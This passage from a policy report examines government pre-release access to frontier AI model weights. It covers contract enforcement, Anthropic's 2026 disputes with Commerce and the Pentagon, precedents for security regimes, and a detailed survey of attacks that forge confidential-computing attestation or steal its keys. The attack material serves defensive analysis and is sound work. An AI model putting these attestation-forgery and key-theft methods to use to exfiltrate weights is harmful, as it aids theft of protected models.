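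Either side could also stall until the testing period ended, as a developer might if it disliked the early results. The parties could plan 25 days of testing and keep five in reserve, which the agency could use only for delays on the developer's side. The agency could not recover time lost through its own failures, so it would have a reason to prepare.

The emergency exception needs two signatures because the government would otherwise decide alone what counts as an emergency. The clause can't remove any legal power officials have to proceed without the developer's consent, but it can require them to name that power in writing.

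The exit records can't rule out a hidden copy, as the earlier example of two agencies with identical deletion records showed. If a copy turns up years afterwards, the developer can rely on the duty to report later leaks and the fixed payment.

### Whether a developer could hold the government to it

If the auditor discovers on day 14 that the agency has copied the decrypted weights to an unlisted machine, the developer can withhold the next key, but that doesn't affect the copy. To get the copy deleted, the developer needs the agency's cooperation or a court order.

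The US Court of Federal Claims can award money when the government breaks a contract. The developer would have to show that the agreement was a binding contract and that the official who signed it had authority to sign. Many memorandums of understanding would not qualify, because they record intentions without committing either side to anything. The developer would also have to prove a loss, which is difficult if the copy never left the agency. The draft clause sets a fixed payment so that the developer does not have to prove its loss.

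But the payment would probably be small. Federal law forbids agencies from promising money that Congress hasn't provided, so an agency generally can't offer unlimited compensation for a model worth billions of dollars. Courts are also reluctant to order the government to carry out a contract, so the developer might win damages but be unable to get the copy deleted.

A written promise of secrecy could also support a claim for compensation under the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a chemical company could seek such compensation if the Environmental Protection Agency disclosed or used its trade secrets in breach of an explicit promise of confidentiality in the law, but not for data it had submitted when the law made no such promise. A developer that hands over model weights relying only on an informal conversation is closer to the second situation.

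Classification could defeat either claim. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that the evidence was too secret for a court to decide who was at fault, and it gave neither side a remedy. If a breach happened on a classified server, the developer could also be left without a remedy, even though its weights were already on the wrong machine. The agreement should therefore name a cleared arbitrator in advance, as far as the agency's rules on arbitration allow, and require an unclassified summary of every failed check.

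The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without authorisation. Only prosecutors can bring charges under it.

A developer could therefore enforce the clause against an agency most reliably before releasing a key. After that, its legal remedies are slow and mostly monetary. Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026 show how slow these remedies are and reveal pressures that an access agreement wouldn't remove.

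### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. In practice, the public lost access to the models until 1 July.

The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of section 3(c). It certainly conflicts with the order's tone, but the legal conflict is less clear. Section 3(c) provides only that section 3 itself does not authorise licensing, and section 5(a) preserves departments' powers under other laws, including export control.

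A model clause could not have prevented the shutdown. The agency that signs an access agreement can't waive the Commerce Department's powers, and the dispute was about who could use Anthropic's public service, not the state of a government server. The shutdown also ended before a lawsuit would normally have made much progress.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

In the other dispute, which began with a contract, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. The department ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products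 in their work for the department.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the first designation because that statute requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation.

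Anthropic waited 177 days for its first final ruling and 206 days for the second, which it has since challenged. An access window would have closed long before either ruling.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, but the appeals court still gave weight to the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. Attestation could largely address the concern about updates, because Anthropic can't change the model unnoticed if the server loads only a model whose manifest the agency has approved. It would not address the concern about training, because a matching hash would confirm that the model contains the restrictions the Pentagon objected to.

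Second, holding the keys could itself make a developer look like a risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) interprets the ruling as covering suppliers whose actions could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary. A developer that can lock an agency out by withholding a key has that ability. A good motive may not help. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

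This risk is probably small during the access window, when officials are testing a model they haven't bought, but it is much larger if soldiers or network defenders depend on the model every day. A purchase contract should therefore list the only grounds on which the developer may refuse a key, and let the agency keep using the model for a limited time during a dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion referred to functions that the Pentagon considered "contractually authorized and necessary", so a contract that expressly permits a refusal would at least give the developer a better argument.

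### The argument that the system is licensing

Critics say developers have no real choice about taking part. The LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* called the order a de facto licensing requirement soon after Trump signed it. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion from later events. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. The wider launch followed after the administration reportedly approved it on 8 July. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

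Some evidence points the other way. The five companies had agreed to share unreleased models with CAISI before the order existed. The final order also asks for only 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the secrecy but accepts that the government has no general legal power to make companies hand over their models, short of invoking the Defense Production Act.

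"Licensing" seems a fair word for the GPT-5.6 episode, since a company held back a general release until officials were satisfied. But two cases in one summer don't establish that every developer now needs permission. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether officials consider approval mandatory or were asking companies to cooperate voluntarily.

A developer can enforce a trust chain condition only if it can risk refusing the government. If it fears an export ban, it may send its weights to an unattested server even when its agreement allows it to refuse. This is a strong reason for the government to require its own agencies to meet the condition, since the developer would then not have to refuse anything.

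The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the developer's position somewhat. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model by citing imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way. Officials could still cite a different reason for restricting a model, such as ordinary export policy.

The condition could become a licensing requirement in effect if developers needed a review before releasing a model and agencies reviewed only models from developers with attested servers. The clause should therefore cover only the machines through which the government gets access.

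### Secrecy, speed and outside assessors

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping parts of the process secret. If it published its cyber tests, foreign agencies would learn what the NSA can detect, and a developer could tune its model to score just below the threshold. Hackers could use a list of early partners to choose targets.

Speed also matters because early access is meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers have a similar model, and each week spent negotiating over firmware delays that work.

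De Mooy accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She points out that the government has long published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that trigger an export review, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She asks for a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model, written reasons for any restriction, and an appeal to another authority.

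The case for keeping a trust-chain clause secret is weak, because the clause reveals which kinds of evidence a server must produce but nothing about what officials ask the model. The agency could publish the standard wording and keep the server list and reference values in a classified annex. Publication would also save time, since a developer could prepare its key service months before a window opened.

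In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. She wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security centre, as independent assessors. The tests would not be made public, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. She argues that the extra cost is manageable because these centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

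These centres could also plausibly operate the verifier in the draft clause. Their funding agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers they assess. But they depend on the government, so a developer worried about an agency's conduct might not regard a Pentagon-funded centre as neutral. The developer could reasonably ask to choose among several centres, or to have its own expert check the verifier's software.

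Liu's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. These criteria could extend the trust chain well beyond government. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had early access, with no published rules for choosing them. If any of them receives model weights, its servers are as attractive a target as an agency's. The criteria could require attested machines for partners that hold the weights, and ordinary account security for those that only send queries.

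### How similar conditions have worked

The government has made security a condition of access for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reviewed seven such regimes in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concluded that a regime needs an organisation with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied.

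Several of their cases illustrate problems that a trust-chain condition could have:

| Regime | What went wrong | Risk for a trust-chain condition |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Some companies didn't fully follow voluntary standards; Congress made enforcement possible in 2005 | Agencies may ignore a condition that nobody can enforce |
| Chemical plants | Officials left cybersecurity guidance unchanged for over a decade, and the law behind the programme expired in 2023 | Approved values may go out of date |
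| Health records | Investigative staff fell by 30% from 2010 to 2023 while incidents rose | Nobody may have time to read the evidence |
| Payment cards | Some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, and insecure companies got certificates | A faulty verifier may pass a bad server |

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produced the best security because little data on performance is public. Their review is therefore better evidence of how such schemes fail than of how much protection a successful one gives.

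FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, is probably the nearest precedent. An outside assessor evaluates a provider, and agencies can then reuse the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in January 2024 that agencies' use of FedRAMP authorisations grew by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. Estimated costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. But the programme couldn't keep up with demand, and Mitch and colleagues note that some agencies responded to the delays by using unapproved services. An agency with 30 days and an unapproved server would be tempted to do the same. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster process that relies more on automated evidence, which is closer to how attestation works.

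The Pentagon's experience is a warning about self-reporting. Since 2017, contractors that hold certain sensitive defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements, but for years the department largely relied on them to report their own compliance. It announced a programme of outside checks, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and published the first version in January 2020. The requirement began to appear in contracts only on 10 November 2025, almost six years later. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment, with wider use of outside certification due to begin a year later. A company that meets most of the requirements can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to fix the rest, which is six times the length of an access window.

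When contractors exaggerate, the Justice Department can use the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. Whistleblowers can bring cases themselves and keep a share of the proceeds. The department began a campaign against false cybersecurity statements in 2021, and its settlements include these:

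| Organisation | Year | Payment | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | Failed to put required controls in place |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a false security score and was slow to correct it |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a non-compliant system for defence work |
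| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies genetic sequencing systems with security flaws |

The MORSECORP case is the most instructive for attestation. The company scored itself at 104 on a scale from −203 to 110, and an outside consultant later scored it at −142. Software can't measure all 110 requirements, because some concern training and paperwork. But a signed attestation report would have made it much harder to overstate compliance with those that depend on a machine's settings.

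These cases offer little help to a developer whose weights an agency has mishandled. The Act protects the government's money, so an agency can't be the defendant, and damages go to the Treasury and any whistleblower. The Act could apply to a cloud company that an agency pays to run attested servers if the company falsifies its attestation evidence. A developer that shares a model for free makes no claim for payment, so it would generally fall outside the Act even if its own statements about security were false.

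### Costs for smaller developers and agencies

Security rules of this kind tend to cost small organisations more in proportion to their size. The Pentagon estimated that an outside CMMC assessment would cost a small company just over $100,000, not including the cost of meeting the requirements. Mitch and colleagues found that small health-care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that federal rules required.

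A small developer would need a key service, a hardware security module, on-call staff and a lawyer who understands both attestation and federal contracts. It would also have less power to refuse an agency's terms, so small developers would benefit most from a standard clause that gave them the protections larger companies had already negotiated. A small developer could also pay an independent firm to hold its keys. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A size threshold makes less sense here, because a small company's weights could be just as dangerous in the wrong hands.

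Agencies would save the most by sharing systems. If assessing a standard program for running models costs $2 million, spreading that over 40 evaluations, the number CAISI had completed by May, would bring the cost to $50,000 each. An agency that built its own system to examine one model would pay the full $2 million. Using one or two shared facilities would also give attackers fewer targets, though a break-in at either would expose more models.

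Most of the smaller organisations that the order is meant to help, such as rural hospitals and community banks, shouldn't hold model weights. They can use a covered model through the developer's servers and meet much simpler conditions, such as strong logins and limits on who has an account. If agencies required a full trust chain from every user, they would exclude many of the organisations that early access is supposed to protect.

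## How well attestation has resisted attack

The draft clause protects the developer only if a compromised server fails the attestation check. If the server can still produce a report that passes, the key service will release the model's key and nobody will notice. Researchers have produced such false reports many times on Intel and AMD hardware. Some of their attacks need only administrator control of the server, while others need a few minutes of physical access to the opened machine.

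### Early losses of attestation keys

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect part of a single program, were an early form of confidential computing. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract an SGX attestation key using software alone. Intel patched its processors and replaced the keys, but in 2020 another team used an attack called SGAxe to extract a key from an updated machine.

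AMD's first version of SEV had a flaw that patches couldn't fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that each chip signed its attestation reports with one permanent key, so an attacker could load old firmware, extract the key and then forge reports for any later version. AMD responded with SEV-SNP, in which the signing keys change when the firmware does.

A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on SGX (Downfall, 2023), SEV-SNP (CacheWarp, 2023) and Intel's TDX (TDXdown, 2024). HyperTheft, also from 2024, is the most relevant to this report because it extracted a model's weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

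### Attacks on server memory

Recent physical attacks exploit a compromise that chipmakers made to protect more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that the older SGX on desktop chips supported up to 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while server chips support up to a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel and AMD adopted simpler encryption:

ciphertext = Enc(*k*, address, data)

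The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. Old ciphertext also still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect when it reads an earlier value instead of the latest one. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing guarantee freshness.

Four of the five attacks below use an *interposer*, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. All five assume that the attacker controls the server's software. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory. The cost figures for Battering RAM and WireTap come from the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025).

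| Attack | Products tested | Physical access | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's response | Can an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to a memory module | About $10 | Access to protected memory; false reports | AMD added a check at start-up | Yes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Brief, to fit an interposer | Under $50 | Control of SGX memory; false reports on SEV-SNP | Physical attacks are out of scope | No |
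| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Enough to fit an interposer | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Physical attacks are out of scope | No |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | About three minutes | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine | Neither company planned a fix | No |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Minutes, once | $159 | Control of protected TDX machines; false TDX reports; less on AMD | Physical attacks are out of scope | No |

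These attacks have become much cheaper. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The three-minute figure for TEE.fail comes from Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The $159 for DDRop covers parts but not assembly or research. The DDRop team has published its designs. DDRop is also harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers, which had to slow the memory down.

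TEE.fail did the most direct damage to attestation. The stolen Intel key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which means the machine has all its security updates. A developer that required this status would have accepted reports signed with that key.

With DDRop, the researchers started their own virtual machine and, without stealing a key, made its signed report describe somebody else's approved software. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that Intel's stronger, optional memory-protection mode would keep an attacker from tampering with other customers' machines but would not prevent this forgery. The forgery is the bigger problem for a developer sending out weights, because the key service gives the model's key to any machine that presents the right report.

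AMD's fix for BadRAM, a check at start-up, lasted about a year. Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades the check because its interposer starts interfering only afterwards. An attack that first required physical access can also become possible through software alone. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reports that researchers used a script to achieve a BadRAM-like effect on Windows computers. They estimated that vulnerable product lines made up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory. The result doesn't apply directly to servers, but an agency should ask whether software can rewrite the configuration of its memory modules.

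### Attacks that need no physical access

A virtual machine runs under a *hypervisor*, software that the host machine's operator controls. Vendors promise that confidential computing will protect the virtual machine even from a malicious hypervisor. Between January and November 2026, researchers disclosed at least six sets of attacks in which a hypervisor could defeat that protection.

| Disclosure (2026) | Products tested or affected | What the attacker must control | What an attacker could obtain | Can an update fix it? |
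|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Ability to run code inside a protected machine; a private key | Yes |
| Five TDX flaws (February) | Intel TDX | Hypervisor, for the worst flaw | Full control of a protected machine | Yes |
| Fabricked (April) | AMD Zen 5 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Control of protected memory; false reports | Yes |
| BadFuse (May) | AMD EPYC 7413 | Hypervisor and stored firmware | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys | Unclear |
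| Mior (November) | AMD EPYC 9135 | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and an attached device | Control of protected memory; false reports | Yes |
| Skyfall (November) | AMD EPYC | Hypervisor | A disk-encryption key from a test machine | Yes |

Of these attacks, only Mior needs extra equipment, a device for which the team used a graphics card. The attacks are also reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate for Fabricked. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave access to protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. Mior worked with AMD's optional ciphertext hiding switched on, so that setting does not replace the fix.

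The attack requires control of the motherboard firmware, which the operator of a server normally has. The Mior team pointed out that AMD's own security model treats this firmware as untrusted. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' summary, describes the attack as software-only.

The team ran Mior on only one processor but thinks two older, untested generations may also be vulnerable. To recover the disk key with Skyfall, the researchers altered the test machine to pause at a convenient moment, though they say a real attacker could use a known technique instead.

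Five of the six disclosures concern AMD, partly because of where researchers looked. The memory attacks did more damage to Intel's attestation than to AMD's, so the count doesn't show that Intel is the safer choice. A single review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), reported the five Intel flaws. The worst could make a protected machine readable while the operator moved it between servers. An agency that never needs to move a running model could disallow such moves.

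### Attacks on GPUs

The main GPU attacks of 2026 did not break the confidential mode of the Hopper or Blackwell chips that would run a frontier model, but they do raise doubts about the layers beneath it.

Two of the attacks use Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells until neighbouring bits flip. *GPUBreach* (2026) shows how these flips can let an attacker tamper with machine-learning models, steal cryptographic keys and gain higher privileges on the main processor, but it demonstrates the full attack on only one GPU. Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory as the defence. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports that the newer GPUThor attack casts doubt on that advice for workstation cards.

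In November a researcher known as Kate used a brief disturbance in the power supply to alter locked fuses on Nvidia's GA100, the chip in the A100. Fuses are one-time switches that store permanent settings and secrets. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that she had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra design the circuit board for the attack, so such attacks may be getting easier for people without a hardware laboratory.

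Her result is relevant because Nvidia stores the private signing key of newer GPUs in fuses. Altering a fuse does not by itself reveal a key, and the GA100 is an older design. But on AMD's chip, Shen and Qin used the ability to write fuses to recover a secret they could not read directly. Nvidia should be able to tell a developer whether it has tested Hopper and Blackwell against this kind of attack.

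An attacker may not need to break the GPU. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to pass Nvidia's attestation with a GPU report from a different computer, while their own workload ran without protection. Placing the GPU's report inside the processor's report doesn't prevent this, because an attacker with the processor's key can sign the combined report too.

### What one stolen key is worth

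An attacker with a processor's attestation key can forge reports from protected servers that don't exist, whereas breaking into one server yields only what is on that server. The attacker writes a report with the approved measurements, the verifier's fresh nonce and a public key of their own, then signs it with the stolen key. The signature will be valid, and the certificate will trace back to the chipmaker. The key service will then encrypt the model's key with the attacker's public key, and the attacker can decrypt it on any computer.

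The stolen key doesn't have to come from the agency's server. If the key service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker can buy a second-hand server and work on it at home for as long as necessary. Suppose each chip independently has a one-in-a-million chance of having lost its key, and there are a million of them in use. The chance that at least one stolen key exists is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

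If the key service accepts only eight listed servers with two processors each, the same formula gives about 0.0016%. The real risk is higher because an attacker would concentrate on those 16 processors, but a key from any other server would be useless. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list of approved processors. The server list in Annex A of the draft clause can therefore improve security as well as record-keeping, provided the key service checks each processor's identity against it.

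AMD limits the value of a stolen key in another way. In simplified form, SEV-SNP derives the signing secret for firmware version *v* from a root seed:

*k*(*v*) = H applied 255 − *v* times to the seed

Someone who steals the secret for version 20 can hash it to get the secret for version 19, but can't work backwards to get the one for version 21. Once AMD fixes a flaw in version 21, a developer can refuse everything older and the stolen secret stops working. This is a good design, but Shen and Qin recovered the seed on an EPYC 7413, from AMD's Milan generation. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the secret for every version, so raising the minimum version no longer helps. The developer would have to reject that chip, and might sensibly reject all Milan processors because it can't tell which ones have had their seeds extracted.

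The chipmaker can revoke a stolen key's certificate only after someone discovers the theft. The verifier can't distinguish a report forged with that key from a real one, so the theft would probably be discovered some other way, for example if the model's weights appeared for sale.

A genuine report can also mislead the developer. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested connections, in which the client checks a server's report while setting up encryption. His team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing service for WhatsApp. Encrypting the model's key for a public key inside the report should be less exposed than relying on the connection,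 but small differences between protocols matter a lot, so the developer should ask for a formal security analysis of the exact exchange it will use.

### Whether physical attacks should count

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel likewise stressed that the Battering RAM and WireTap teams assumed direct access to the hardware. Both companies took the same position on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

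The vendors have a reasonable case, because they published this exclusion before the attacks and designed the products for data centres with guards and locked racks. But the technology is sold mainly as a way to protect customers' data even from the cloud provider, which employs the guards and holds the keys to the racks. Whether the exclusion matters depends on who owns the data centre and whether anyone needs protection from that owner.

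| Where the model runs | Who controls the building | Who relies on attestation | Effect of excluding physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers, through queries | Developer | Agency, if its prompts are secret | Serious: the developer could read the prompts |
| Dedicated environment at an independent cloud provider | Cloud provider | Both sides | Moderate: the provider has little reason to cheat, but the state could compel it |
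| Dedicated environment in the developer's data centre | Developer | Agency, mainly | Serious: the developer controls the machine that hides the prompts |
| Government machines | Agency | Developer | Serious: the agency could take the weights |

The exclusion of physical attacks does the most harm on government machines, where the developer most needs proof. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker might get the brief access they need through data-centre insiders, supply-chain tampering, or compulsion by the authorities. SecurityWeek reported a similar list from the Battering RAM team. A developer dealing with a government agency has to consider compelled access even when the machines are at a commercial cloud provider.

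Attestation still has some value in an agency's own building. Without it, an administrator could copy the weights with a few commands and might later call it a mistake. Stealing them from an attested server requires someone to open it in a guarded room, install a device and compromise the host's software. That takes planning, probably involves more than one person, and is hard to excuse as an accident. This might deter an individual, but it would not deter an agency whose leaders had decided to take the model.

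Better chips won't settle the dispute soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic. One reason it gives is that Intel has already discontinued the desktop version of SGX that resisted this kind of attack, and did so partly for performance reasons.

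AMD sells protection against physical attack in another product line, the tamper-resistant Versal devices announced on 12 November 2026 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). The devices show that AMD sees a market for such protection, and government buyers could ask for it in servers. But they are separate from the EPYC processors that run AI servers, so they don't show that AMD could protect a terabyte of server memory at an acceptable speed and price. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that hardware checks on AI will need strong anti-tamper protection, possibly against states.

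### How long recovery takes

After a flaw becomes known, the chipmaker writes a fix, the server maker builds it into its own firmware, and the agency installs it and restarts the server. The verifier then raises the minimum version it accepts, and every server has to attest again. The developer should also replace any data key that a vulnerable server has held. Recent cases have taken months:

| Flaw | Fix | Public disclosure |
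|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | July and October 2025; April 2026 for some embedded chips | January 2026 |
| Five TDX flaws | September to December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Fabricked | Firmware updates, after a report to AMD in August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Skyfall | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; server makers' firmware planned for November | November 2026 |
| Mior | Processor firmware dated 12 August 2026; server makers' firmware planned for December | November 2026 |
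| TEE.fail | None | October 2025 |
| DDRop | None | September 2026 |

Researchers usually keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. This protects most customers, but it also means a verifier can keep approving machines that the vendor knows are vulnerable. AMD knew about Fabricked for about eight months before the public did. Any intelligence service that found the flaw on its own could have used it during that time.

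A flaw can stay dangerous for years. The first stage of Shen and Qin's attack exploits a weakness that AMD had mentioned, without technical details, in a 2021 security bulletin. Nobody had published a working attack when Shen and Qin reported theirs to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. A developer should therefore read old bulletins for the chips an agency plans to use, and not assume that a flaw is harmless because nobody has exploited it.

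Installing a fix is separate from proving that it has been installed. Intel sent customers the TDX updates by December 2025, but planned to wait until after the disclosure on 10 February 2026 to start TCB Recovery, the process that lets an outside party check whether a machine has the latest updates. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware and firmware that an attestation report depends on. An agency could therefore have patched its server in the autumn and had no standard way to prove it to a developer until February.

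These delays are long compared with a 30-day window. A window that opened on 13 November, when The Hacker News reported Mior, would have closed on 13 December, perhaps before the server's maker had released the December firmware. The draft clause gives the agency 72 hours to install a security fix, but the agreement should also say what happens when no fix exists. The right response will depend on the flaw. For StackWarp, a researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) advised operators to consider, as a workaround, temporarily switching off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once, on their most sensitive machines. For Mior, the developer might reasonably withhold the key until the firmware arrived.

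Even a routine fix interrupts work. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers had to patch their own operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines. During an access window, the assessor would also have to approve the new measurements.

No firmware version is safe against physical attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop, so a developer can't recover from them by requiring an update. It can only change which machines it accepts and how closely they are guarded.

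### Ordinary failures

Attestation can also fail without an attacker. Operators have little reason to publish these failures, so it is hard to say how common they are, but some are predictable from how the checks work.

A verifier outage stops any server that has to restart or renew its lease. The worst time for an outage is just after a serious flaw is disclosed, when the verifier's load is highest because customers everywhere are patching and restarting their machines. The agency should patch its servers in stages and confirm that the first server can get its key before restarting the rest.

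Outdated reference values can cause attestation to reject patched servers and accept vulnerable ones. This happens, for example, if the agency installs an urgent fix on half its servers before anyone has added the new measurement to the list. An administrator under pressure can then restore service most quickly by removing the fix. The agency can avoid this by registering the new value before installation, as with any firmware update.

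The most dangerous response to a failed check is to disable the check. In a hypothetical deployment, 20 servers each renew their leases every 12 hours for 30 days, for a total of 1,200 checks. If 0.5% fail for innocent reasons, staff will deal with six false alarms. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody tampers with a server during the 30 days, and a 50% chance that the check catches it. The expected number of real alarms is then 0.005, so only about one alarm in 1,200 is real. Staff who override every alarm will almost always be right, so they will probably get into the habit.

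An attacker can exploit that habit by causing an outage and waiting for someone to bypass the check. The best protection is to make false alarms rare and to give staff an alternative, such as a backup verifier or a spare server that has already passed. The two signatures that the draft clause requires for a suspension should also slow people down. After a suspension, someone should run the missed checks and compare the results with the log, since a server may have changed while it was unchecked.

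### A verdict by attacker

Attestation works well against a remote criminal. Nearly all the processor attacks described here require control of the host, which the criminal would have to gain first. If the criminal replaced the server's firmware or operating system in the process, the server would probably fail its next attestation check. The criminal's better options are to exploit a flaw in the approved software or steal an evaluator's password, and attestation prevents neither. A criminal who gained full control of the host through a weak management controller would have the same powers as a dishonest administrator.

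Attestation offers real but unreliable protection against a cloud administrator who works only through software. To defeat it on a fully updated server, the administrator needs a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed. The disclosures of 2026 suggest that such flaws are not rare, and those behind Fabricked and Mior let the host defeat the protection completely. A developer can reasonably count on attestation to stop a curious or careless employee, but not a skilled one who has months to prepare. If that employee can also open the racks, $159 of parts may be enough to defeat attestation.

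How well attestation protects against a government insider depends on the person's job. It does not stop an evaluator who misuses a valid login. It makes theft considerably harder for an administrator who has no access to the machine room, as it does for an administrator at a cloud company. It is a weak barrier against a technician who services the servers unaccompanied, and in that case the agency's rules on who may enter the room matter more than its choice of processor.

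No developer should rely on today's server chips against a state that has physical possession of the machine. University researchers have defeated the chips' protection with cheap parts, and a state has better laboratories and more time. All these results come from laboratories, but the lack of a public case elsewhere would be poor evidence of safety, because a state that succeeded could keep it secret. The state may be a foreign power that has intercepted a server during delivery, or the government that runs the evaluation. A developer that doesn't trust that government with the weights shouldn't hand them over because a server in the government's own building passes attestation.

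## Adding physical and network checks

Someone who defeats attestation still has to reach the server and get the weights out of the building. Guards, locks and network equipment can make both harder, and they keep working even if the server's own chips have failed.

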